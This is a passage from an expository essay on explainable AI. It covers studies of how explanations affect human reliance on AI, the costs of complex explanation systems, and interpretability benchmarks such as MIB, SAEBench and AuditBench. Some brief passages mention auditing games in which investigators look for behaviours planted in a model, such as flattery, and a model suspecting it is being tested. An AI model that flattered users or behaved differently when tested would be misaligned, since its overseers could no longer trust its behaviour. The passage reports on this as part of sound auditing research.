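Now suppose that the AI is right about 95 reviews instead of 84, and that people accept its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. With the explanation, people answer about 2.3 more reviews correctly when the AI is right and about 0.9 fewer when it is wrong. Total accuracy rises by more than a point, although people still catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Reporting only the average would make the explanation look like a success, but a bank that relies on officers to catch the model's mistakes should regard it as a failure.

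Bansal and colleagues tried to make people less likely to accept an AI's uncertain answers by adapting the explanations to its confidence. When the AI's confidence was high, the screen showed only the evidence for its answer. When its confidence was lower, the screen also showed the evidence for the alternative. People did agree less often with the uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Someone who doubts an answer still has to work out the right one. And when the AI was confident but wrong, participants saw only the evidence for the wrong answer.

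Better-written explanations didn't solve the problem either. In one version, a researcher picked the most convincing phrase for each side of a review. On the beer reviews, 70% of the participants who saw these phrases found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly higher. A bank that chose explanations by asking its officers which they found useful could easily choose these.

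### When people find out that the AI was wrong

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlights supporting its answer raised people's accuracy by about 5% compared with the baseline. Bansal and colleagues think this was because most of the AI's mistakes on the book reviews were ones that most people could recognise. Participants learned after each review whether they had answered correctly, so those who repeatedly saw the AI make obvious mistakes would have learned to check its highlights more critically.

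That account of the role of feedback is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because everyone received feedback, including people who saw no explanations. To test the idea, researchers would have to show the same explanations with and without feedback and check whether feedback made people better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers.

It also means these results came from unusually favourable conditions. A loan officer doesn't learn within seconds whether she was right. She may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and she never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. She therefore has little chance to discover that the model refuses too many people of a particular kind, however carefully she reads its explanations.

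### How much an explanation could add

Some tasks leave more room for an explanation to help than others. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to measure that room before anyone tests the explanation. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often every combination of facts leads to each outcome and always makes the best choice. The ideal decision-maker's average score with information V is

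R(V) = average over V of [ max over actions a of E(u(a, s) | V) ]

Here s is the true state of the world, such as whether the applicant would repay, and u(a, s) is the value of taking action a in that state. E(u | V) is the average value of an action, given the information in V. If the only goal is accuracy, u is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and R(V) is the highest accuracy anyone could reach with V.

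A program computes the explanation from the case file and the model's answer. An ideal decision-maker who already has both would gain nothing from the explanation, since she could work it out herself. If explanations help real people, it is because people miss information in the file or don't know how to interpret it.

Guo and colleagues then define three quantities:

- the value of the information in the case: R(file) − R(nothing)
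- the part of it that people don't already use: R(file) − R(people's own decisions)
- the gain in practice: people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

The second quantity depends on what an ideal analyst could infer from people's decisions, including from their regular mistakes. Suppose that 60% of the bank's applicants would repay. A decision-maker who knew only this would lend to everyone and be right 60% of the time. With the whole file, the ideal decision-maker is right 85% of the time, so the file is worth 25 points. If an analyst who saw only the officers' decisions could be right 83% of the time, the officers are already using 23 of those 25 points. There is little left for an explanation to reveal, however good it is. If the analyst could manage only 65%, there would be 20 points left. (These figures are invented too.)

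Guo and colleagues used these measures to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Their own decisions contained only about a fifth of the information available in the reviews, so they had a lot of room to improve. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI raised accuracy by 10 points (7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11).

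The other was the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations added almost no information beyond what their decisions already reflected. The measured effects ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2. The explanation of the AI's answer on the book reviews did add some information, and it had an effect of 1 point (0 to 2).

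The reanalysis gives a convincing reason why the two experiments had such different results. But Guo and colleagues already knew the results when they applied their measures. They say the framework would have predicted the failure on sentiment if someone had used it beforehand, but predicting the results of a new experiment would be a better test. They also had to recreate the explanations for the hotel reviews because the original data didn't include them.

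At most about 3 of the 10 points gained on the hotel reviews seem to come from highlighting the right words. Another group in the experiment saw highlights on randomly chosen words. These can't show anyone which words matter, but they still raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10). They served as a control, like the random networks researchers use to check SAEs and heat maps. The intervals for the two kinds of highlights overlap, so even the 3-point difference may be chance.

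Nobody knows why the random highlights helped. They may have made people read more closely. They may also have made the AI look more authoritative, and people who followed it more often would have done better because it was far more accurate than they were at this task. If so, the experiment that appears to show the clearest benefit from explanations is partly another example of persuasion.

### Explanations that taught people something

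An explanation can improve a person's later decisions as well as the current one. A junior loan officer who understands why the model disagrees with her may judge later applications better, including those she handles without the model. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* by asking people to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, a task that most people find hard.

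One of these people was Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it suits her fitness level and takes place indoors. A contrastive explanation covers only why the AI chose pilates over the exercise you were probably going to choose. It explains that many people would pick resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

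A contrastive explanation compares two answers for the same case, whereas a counterfactual changes the case. In a contrastive explanation for Natalie, our refused applicant, the loan officer might read that most officers would approve her because of her eleven years in the same job, but that her debts count for more.

To write such an explanation, the system has to guess what the person is thinking. Buçinca and colleagues trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the choices of ordinary people. For each consideration, the system computes

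difference = weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

If flexibility has a weight of 2 (an invented number), the difference on that goal is also 2, because pilates meets it (1) and resistance training doesn't (0). Both exercises take place indoors, so the difference for location is 0 and the explanation leaves it out. A language model then turns the remaining differences into a few sentences.

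The experiment included 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The researchers measured learning by scores on the last five, adjusting for scores on the first five. People who had received contrastive explanations got 47% of the last five right, compared with 39% for those who had received ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had received no help. The gain of 8 points over ordinary explanations is less than half a question out of five, but it is statistically significant.

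The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is the most reliable part of this result. The comparison with people who had no help is weaker because the researchers removed participants who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI, which could make those groups look better than they were. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show how much either kind added to the answer alone. The final questions came straight after the practice, so it's unclear whether people would remember anything a month later.

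Contrastive explanations didn't reduce overreliance. The AI gave a poor recommendation in four of the 14 cases, and people followed it 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. On those cases, people using the AI were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, the system compared it with an exercise that was also wrong, and usually worse. The explanation therefore correctly supported the better of two bad options, which may be one reason it didn't reduce overreliance.

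In another version, people made their own choice first and then saw an explanation of why the AI's was better. Earlier research had found that people are less likely to follow bad advice if they decide first, but people in this version followed it 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at someone's own choice is especially persuasive. People in this group also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw the contrastive explanation before deciding.

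These results suggest using contrastive explanations to train people, on cases where someone has already checked the AI's answer. The qualities that make these explanations effective at correcting mistakes could also lead people to abandon correct decisions.

### Difficulty, effort and time

The largest coordinated attempt to answer these questions was the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Its teams built explanation systems and tested them with users. According to the programme's retrospective, users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make their performance worse.

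These conclusions fit the later evidence well, since people needed help with deceptive reviews but hardly any with beer reviews. Another of the retrospective's conclusions, that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Both can be true if the effect of an explanation depends on whether the reader knows enough to recognise a bad reason. A highlighted phrase can reveal the AI's mistake to someone who would have got the case right without help, as may have happened with the book reviews, but mislead someone who would have got it wrong.

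In medicine, effort matters almost as much as accuracy, because a doctor who spends longer on one patient has less time for the next. Haag's meta-analysis counts only correct answers, so it can't show whether explanations save time or add to it. Herm's 2023 experiment with prospective doctors measured mental effort and time as well as performance on a task with medical images. According to Haag, explanations of why the AI gave a particular answer were associated with much less mental effort and better performance than explanations of how the model works in general or of what would change its answer. This is a reason to prefer the first kind, which is shorter, but it doesn't show whether that kind is better than no explanation.

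A hospital could work out whether explanations are worth the time they take to read. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans a day and spends 20 seconds on the explanation for each, or about 33 minutes in total. If the explanations raise her accuracy by half a percentage point, they prevent one mistake every two days, which is one for every 67 minutes she spends reading them. That would be well worth the time if the mistake were a missed cancer, but not if it were a mislabelled file. It also wouldn't be worthwhile if a second reader could catch more mistakes in the same 67 minutes.

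The measures proposed by Guo and colleagues can help a hospital decide whether such a trial is worth running. The researchers applied these measures to records of chest X-rays, where the decision was whether to order an invasive test for heart disease. Making the best use of everything in the records would have improved the average outcome by about a quarter over a decision based only on how common the disease was. The explanations themselves, however, which included LIME's and comparisons with similar patients, added little information to what the doctors' decisions already reflected. A doctor could benefit only by using the explanation as a prompt to look at the X-ray again. The analysis simulated doctors' decisions by applying a set of rules to radiology reports, so it can't show whether real doctors would do this.

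## When an explanation system is too complex

The radiologist's 20 seconds are the cost of reading an explanation. That cost doesn't depend on how many weights the X-ray model has, or on how many programs ran before the explanation appeared on her screen. Complexity can therefore mean three things in an explanation system: the complexity of the model, of the explanation that a person reads, and of the machinery that produces the explanation. These can vary separately:

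| System | Model | What the reader gets | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin's rule list | Four rules | The same four rules | None |
| LIME on the bank's model | A small neural network | A few weighted inputs | A program that alters the application and fits a weighted sum |
| Attribution graph | A large language model | Dozens of connected features, for one token | A transcoder, a pruning program and a person who groups the features |
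| Natural language autoencoder | A large language model | A paragraph | Two more language models |

A shorter explanation often takes a more complex system to produce. The autoencoder's paragraph is much easier to read than the graph, but producing it takes two more language models.

A model's complexity also depends on how densely connected it is, as well as on its size. When Gao and colleagues made their sparse language models larger, the trade-off between readability and ability improved. A large model with few connections can therefore be easier to read than a smaller, denser one of similar ability.

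### What slows a reader down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which features of an explanation make it hard to use. Participants read rules about the food preferences and illnesses of imaginary aliens, such as a rule that an alien who is grumpy in rainy weather wants dairy or vegetables. They had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. They predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one was right, or worked out whether it would still be right if one fact about the alien changed.

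People took roughly 10 seconds longer to answer correctly when an explanation had ten rules instead of two, and roughly 20 seconds longer when it had five newly defined concepts instead of one. Each extra rule added about 1 second, and each new concept about 6. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made little difference.

In this experiment, a concept was a combination of conditions that appeared in several rules. The researchers either defined it once and gave it a name or wrote it out in full each time. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the named version, although naming is supposed to make a text simpler. An SAE feature or a group of features in a graph is also a new concept with a name. If the result carries over, grouping 20 features under four new labels may save the reader less time than the graph's smaller size would suggest.

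None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. The results also come from fairly capable readers, since Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding the others mainly for failing the practice questions. The effect of length is less certain than that of new concepts, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether that effect was significant for the food rules or the medical ones.

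An explanation can be short and easy to use without improving anyone's decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others didn't. Everyone saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

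People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights, though they would have been more accurate if they had.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms the flat had, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. People who were shown the model's weights could see why it made this mistake, but in three of the four experiments they corrected it less than people who weren't shown them. The exception was an experiment in which people estimated every price before they learned about the model. In the last experiment, the gap also disappeared when a message drew attention to the flat's unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked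 the flat's unusual layout.

In the first two experiments, people found the eight-input model with visible weights the hardest to predict, and their own price estimates were the least accurate when they used it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest, but it fits their suspicion about too much information.

These results count against the assumption that people will catch a model's mistakes because they can read the model. Readable models can still help people find mistakes, though. The researchers came up with the three-bathroom flat because they could see the large weight on bathrooms. A developer with time to study Rudin's kind of model can look for such cases in advance and add warnings, which someone estimating one price after another is unlikely to do. The results are also limited to members of the public working with one kind of model,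 and estate agents might have noticed the bathrooms.

### How long an explanation should be

A longer explanation takes more time to read but may be more accurate. One way to weigh length against accuracy is to measure both in bits, the yes-or-no digits that computers use. An explanation's score is the number of bits needed to write it down plus the number needed to list the cases it gets wrong. Statisticians look for the explanation with the lowest score, and they call this the minimum description length principle.

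In an invented example, our bank has two explanations of its loan model. One has three rules, takes 60 bits to write and gives the wrong decision for 8% of applications. The other has 40 rules, takes 800 bits and is wrong for 1%. If an explanation is wrong for a share p of n applications, listing its errors takes about n × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

There are only two possible decisions, so anyone who knows which ones are wrong can correct them. H is about 0.402 for an error rate of 8% and 0.081 for 1%, which gives these totals:

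| Applications | Three rules | 40 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 + 402 = about 460 bits | 800 + 81 = about 880 bits |
| 100,000 | 60 + 40,200 = about 40,300 bits | 800 + 8,100 = about 8,900 bits |

The short explanation costs less for 1,000 applications, and the long one costs much less for 100,000. Their costs are equal at about 2,300 applications. The right size therefore depends on how much of the model's behaviour the explanation has to cover, so it makes little sense to ask whether 40 rules are too many before specifying that.

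The bank can use the same calculation to decide when to stop adding rules. Suppose a 41st rule took another 20 bits and reduced the error rate from 1% to 0.9%. It would save about 0.0067 bits per application, so it would be worth adding only if the bank had more than about 3,000 applications.

The number of bits depends on the language the rules are written in. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs. By a standard result, changing the programming language alters this length by at most a fixed amount, however complicated the program is. That amount hardly matters for a model of several terabytes, but it could easily exceed the 60 bits of the three-rule explanation. Nobody can calculate the shortest program in general, so people have to choose a notation and compare explanations written in it.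 The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces a related way to score mathematical explanations of neural networks, which the center hopes to use to verify that a network won't behave dangerously.

Measuring an explanation in bits also leaves out the time people need to use it. Defining a concept once and using its name afterwards usually makes a text shorter, but Lage and colleagues found that it made people slower. If each extra rule takes one second, a loan officer would need 37 seconds longer to apply the bank's 40-rule explanation than its three-rule one. This is a guess, since the experiment stopped at ten rules. Over 100,000 applications, the difference adds up to more than 1,000 hours. The officers would correctly predict 7,000 more of the model's decisions, with about nine extra minutes of work for each one. A computer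 could apply the rules much faster, but it could also run the bank's model directly.

### How errors build up

The machinery can introduce errors that aren't in the model or in the reader's understanding. Imagine that the bank uses one tool to find the active features in its model, a second to label them and a third to summarise the labels for the loan officer. If each stage is faithful in 90% of cases and their errors are independent, all three are faithful in

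0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of cases. To reach 90% overall, each stage would have to be faithful about 96.5% of the time. With ten stages, each would need about 99%.

Errors often aren't independent. The whole chain is faithful in 90% of cases if all three stages fail on the same applications, but in only 70% if they never fail on the same ones. The first case may be worse for an auditor despite the higher percentage, because the applications on which every stage fails are likely to be the unusual ones she wants to investigate.

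The calculation also requires every percentage to measure the same thing, and published figures rarely do. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance in a model's activations isn't necessarily right in 90% of cases, so multiplying that figure by the accuracy of its labels would be meaningless. Finding out how faithful the whole chain is requires testing it end to end.

Errors build up much faster when researchers want a guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 very small models to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They all worked in roughly the same way, by giving much more attention to larger numbers and then copying the number that received the most. The researchers used this explanation to prove that each model was at least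 a certain percentage accurate:

| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every possible input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its main parts | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify those parts | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The models were the same in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because the shorter proofs use approximations, and the researchers had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. When they approximated several of a model's tables of weights separately, each error was small, but the worst possible total was many times larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

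The experiment also gives a reason to keep improving explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for models that the simplified explanation matched more closely. But these models had a single layer and did a task that can be described in one sentence. If a short explanation guarantees so little about such simple models, we shouldn't expect a short explanation of a commercial language model to rule out rare and dangerous behaviour.

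### Whether a large model can be explained at all

Some critics think that large AI models are too complex for any tool to explain. Their argument is a version of Bonini's paradox, in which a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. The London Underground map ignores true distances, which is partly why it is useful for choosing a train but also why it is bad for deciding whether to walk.

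In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott apply this argument to neural networks. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by at least a billion to one. They argue that if this were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a photograph, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

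Researchers can still describe a model's main patterns briefly, but Hendrycks and Hiscott think this will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that seemed to be responsible for one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

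Rao supports part of this argument by proving that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. The explanation may also have to grow very quickly with the number of input variables. For example, a table that divides each variable into ten bands needs 100 entries for two variables and 100 million for eight.

But the proof doesn't establish how many inputs an explanation will get wrong, or whether anyone will care about them. It would hold even if the explanation were wrong only once in a billion cases. The size of a file also doesn't show how short a description of its contents could be. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after someone removes whole layers. They take this as a reason to study patterns across many neurons instead of individual parts, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead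 of molecules. It also suggests that the weights contain a lot of repetition, which makes terabytes a poor estimate of how much there is to explain. And a description of these patterns is short too, so it must also leave out unusual cases.

Comparing an explanation to a compressed file has a further problem, which is that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce every detail. Nobody could compress a telephone directory into a paragraph, but a paragraph can explain how to find a number in it. Much of what a language model stores may be like the directory's entries. That paragraph wouldn't help someone who suspected that a number was wrong, however, and auditors are often in that position. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the opposite premise to Hendrycks and Hiscott, arguing that neural networks contain implicit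 explanations that people can extract and understand. Neither side has shown that its premise holds for the largest models.

### Understanding a part at a time

Even if nobody will understand a whole model, we can still hope to understand the part that matters for a particular question. Rao shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. LIME relies on this when, for example, it explains a model's decision on one loan application.

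Even a small part of a large model may be large. If an auditor needed to understand only a millionth of a ten-terabyte model, and the description was as long as the weights it described, she would have to read ten megabytes. That is about 1.7 million words, which would take about 110 hours at 250 words a minute. A good description should be much shorter than the weights, but the number of neurons that matter for each token increases with the size of the model, so her reading may well get longer as models grow.

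Programmers manage large programs by dividing them into modules, each with a short description. Lee Sharkey's *Sparsify: A mechanistic interpretability research agenda* (2024) proposes something similar for neural networks. Researchers would first rewrite a network in terms of sparse features, then group features that tend to be active together, and then group those groups. At each level, they would look for the shortest description that loses little accuracy. An automated process would then describe each feature using the descriptions of the features connected to it, working forwards and backwards through the network several times.

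This could make a huge model manageable, since a reader could start at the top and look at the details only where necessary. But it relies heavily on the early descriptions. If the process describes a feature as "doctor" when the feature actually detects men, that mistake will affect the descriptions of every feature connected to it. Repeating the process might correct the mistake, or it might make the descriptions consistent but still wrong.

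Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to explaining AI systems one piece at a time, because this doesn't show how the pieces work together, and safety depends on the behaviour of the whole. They still support mechanistic interpretability, but want researchers to coordinate different methods, as biologists do when working out how an organism functions. Their objection is close to Nanda's worry about neurons that are harmless separately but harmful together. Modules work well in software partly because programmers design them to interact in only a few ways, but nothing in ordinary training forces the parts of a neural network to interact in so few ways.

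### Letting an AI do the reading

Another reply to Bonini's paradox is that an AI agent, rather than a person, could read all ten megabytes, or all ten terabytes, and answer the auditor's questions in a few sentences.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent of this kind for ordinary users. Its framework covers the data, the set-up of the analysis, the training process, the model's output, its quality, and how all of this reaches the user. It includes 112 questions that people might ask. A language model would choose among explanation tools and rewrite their results for a data scientist, an analyst or someone with no technical training.

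Many of those questions are reasonable, and a loan officer might well want to know where the bank's data came from. The agent would save her from learning half a dozen tools, but it would also add another stage where errors could occur, and its clear, confident prose could make earlier errors harder to notice. An agent can also overlook useful output from a tool, as happened in AuditBench.

Using AI agents as readers would save time, but it does less to solve the problem of trust, because the agent's answer would still be a short explanation of a complex model and would still leave things out. This matters less when the question is narrow enough for the auditor to check the answer. If the agent told her that a particular applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode, she could change the postcode and run the model, without reading anything the agent had read. But if it told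 her that the model treats applicants fairly, she would have to trust it or investigate for herself.

### When to stop adding parts

An explanation system is too complex when some of its parts are no longer useful enough to justify keeping them. We can judge this by applying four tests to each part, though none is reliable by itself.

Each part of an explanation system should improve a measured result compared with the same system without that part. If the bank adds a summarising model, officers who see the summary should make better or quicker decisions than officers who see only the labels. Karvonen and colleagues applied this test when they left SAE features out of their training data. The test becomes misleading when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone changes nothing, as with the two neurons that could each trigger a refusal. Testing every combination would solve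 this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, from 32 for five parts to 1,024 for ten.

Someone must also be able to find the part's errors without relying on the same system. Rule lists and descriptions of single neurons can meet this condition. A claim that a model suspects it is being tested is much harder to check. People can still miss errors they are able to find, as the experiment with the three-bathroom flat showed. Researchers may also favor claims that are easy to check over claims that matter.

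A complex explanation system should do better than simpler methods on the same task. Many have failed this test so far. Plain probes did better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and in CHIVE's test a predictor that only read the text did as well as those with extra tools. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports that feature-based methods generally failed to beat simpler ones at practical work such as lie detection. The comparison can be unfair, though, if the complex tool made the simpler method possible. Once an SAE has revealed an unexpected concept, engineers can easily train a probe to detect it. A test at that point would favour the probe, although nobody would have known to build it without the SAE.

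An explanation system is also too complex if its readers can't finish an explanation in the time they have. A researcher investigating a serious incident can spend two hours on an attribution graph, but a loan officer with ten minutes for each file can't. It is easy to shorten an explanation by leaving out inconvenient details, and the brief, persuasive result may do more harm than a long explanation that nobody reads. Even a short explanation isn't worth reading if the reader already uses the information in it.

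The answers depend on who is reading the explanation and why. The bank's 40 rules would be far too many for the refused applicant, who needs only the ones that applied to her. A regulator checking how the bank treated 100,000 people could reasonably ask for all 40 rules and a list of the 1,000 decisions the rules get wrong.

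## How to design a test that would show progress

The bank can run its loan model on every application, compare the results with its 40 rules, and list the decisions the rules get wrong. Researchers who explain what happens inside a large network rarely have a right answer to check their explanations against, so they have built several kinds of benchmark that provide one.

### Networks with a known mechanism

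One way to get a right answer is to build it into the network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to carry out known programs. For each program, they assigned every step to a part of the network. They then ran both the program and the network on two inputs and, in each, copied the result of one step from the second run into the first. Training rewarded the network for giving the same output as the program after this swap.

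A network could pass this test while doing some of the work in parts that were supposed to be idle, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the output when they swapped activations in those parts. An older tool, Tracr, writes a program directly into a transformer's weights, but most of those weights are zero, so a method that works on them might fail on an ordinary network. The weights in InterpBench look much more like ordinary ones.

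Because the researchers designed the mechanism, they can count exactly how many of its parts a method finds. They found clear evidence that one search method, ACDC, beats another, subnetwork probing, at least when subnetwork probing selects whole components. This was much less certain from an earlier comparison.

A method can still find every part of a circuit without showing what the parts compute. The networks are also tiny, and each does a single task. Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test SAEs, because a network with one task has too few concepts to need superposition.

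### Shared tasks on ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses ordinary language models instead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, chose tasks such as two-digit arithmetic, school science questions and completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In one part of the benchmark, researchers submit a circuit for a task. A program keeps the circuit as it is and gives the rest of the model the activations it would have on an altered input with a different answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

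f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the altered one. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with nothing kept and 4 for the circuit, f is 0.75. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes, so nobody can win by choosing a flattering size. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, random circuits were on average 0.75 away from a perfect f of 1, and the best methods were 0.02 to 0.03 away.

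A test can also use the model's own behaviour as the right answer, which avoids the artificiality of InterpBench but leaves the true circuit unknown. Mueller and colleagues compared the two approaches by training one network with a known circuit for the same task. The slowest and most exact method, which tests connections one at a time, had the best score on GPT-2. On the network with the known circuit, it had only a 28% chance of ranking a true connection above a false one, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that it did badly because it had fewer examples and ignores how connections act together. A result from one network is weak evidence, but it is a reason to run both kinds of test.

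The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. Replacing this carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps in which the model gives the answer that the carrying algorithm predicts. Across the variables tested, a method that learned its directions from the algorithm's answers usually did best. SAE features did no better than the individual numbers in the model's activations.

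All the methods did poorly at finding the carry in addition. The best averaged 54% in Llama 3.1, and the results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not carry at all, and Anthropic's graphs showed Claude 3.5 Haiku adding in another way. If the models tested don't carry, the low score is correct, and a method with a higher score might only be better at finding a step that the models don't perform.

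Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one competing team added nonlinear steps to the search for variables in a model. For the variable that holds a city's country, this raised the average score in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find variables the model doesn't use.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any function to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In one experiment, Sutter's team got a perfect score on the Mary and John task with language models whose weights were random.

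The competing team's gain may still be real, especially since a simpler version of its method did about as well, but the score alone can't show whether it is. Running the same method on an untrained model would help, and so would limiting how complicated the translation may be. Sutter and colleagues found that a perfect match required progressively simpler translations as a model was trained, so the complexity required may be more informative than the score.

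### Proxy scores for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (2025) collects automatic measures of SAE quality. Some use human labels as the right answers, for example by testing whether a few features are enough to identify the language of a text. Others involve removing features. In one, researchers train a probe on texts in which every doctor is a man, remove the SAE features most associated with gender, and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears.

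David Chanin, who helped build the benchmark, later audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features so that he could compare trained SAEs with a perfect one. At its usual setting, the bias measure ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, scores on this measure and a related one fell during training when the measures were set to remove 500 features at a time, so a team relying on them would conclude that its SAE had been better before training.

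Other measures were sound but noisy. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE to find out how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to reflect more than noise. For the most reliable measure, which uses 113 sets of labelled texts instead of the original five, a difference of less than 0.01 was enough. One setting of a removal measure required a difference of 0.083, nearly as large as its average score of 0.094.

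The noise matters because most new SAE designs are small changes to old ones. When Chanin compared four similar designs, he could reliably distinguish them with only seven of 34 measures. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which Nanda's team had found to be a poor guide to how useful an SAE was. This part of the audit used a single language model, so the measures may work better on others.

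### Planted and natural behaviour

In an auditing game such as AuditBench, investigators try to identify a behaviour that researchers trained into a model, so the right answer is known. This task is much closer to an auditor's work than finding a circuit is. But an investigator can score well by detecting traces of the extra training, or by guessing common faults such as flattery, without learning how the behaviour works.

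CHIVE gets its right answers from experiments with edited prompts. I think this is the best source so far, because nobody has to plant a behaviour or assume an algorithm. But a predictor who knows how language models usually react to such edits can do well without knowing anything about the particular model being tested.

### Whether the field needs one benchmark

Each kind of benchmark has a different weakness, and Barez and colleagues list evaluation and benchmarking among the field's open problems. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, hopes explanation research will have an equivalent of ImageNet, the contest in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Computer vision researchers agreed that progress on ImageNet was progress in their field.

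Testing explanations raises two problems that ImageNet, a test of image recognition, did not have. Researchers disagree about what the right explanation is, and a correct explanation may be of no use to anyone. With ImageNet, people could label a photograph of a dog without knowing how any program worked, and naming objects correctly was useful in itself.

Teams could also raise a single score without explaining the model any better. MIB keeps some of its test questions private, with names that don't appear in the public ones, so teams can't memorise the answers. But this doesn't stop them from using a translation flexible enough to find a carried digit in any model.

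Another objection is that a shared benchmark would favour explanations of simple things, because those are the cases with known answers. MIB's test for variables excludes every example that the model gets wrong, but an auditor would want to start with those. Mueller and colleagues suggest that later versions could cover mistakes. They also included tasks that few people had studied, to discourage methods that work only on familiar ones.

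Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Srinivas, don't want a universal benchmark for studies with people, since the task, the user and the meaning of success all vary. This is compatible with Srinivas's personal hope, which concerns understanding model internals. A reasonable compromise would be for studies to use a common test design rather than a single score. Auditors, doctors and loan officers could each have their own task, as long as every study used the same comparisons and counted costs the same way.

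### One study in full

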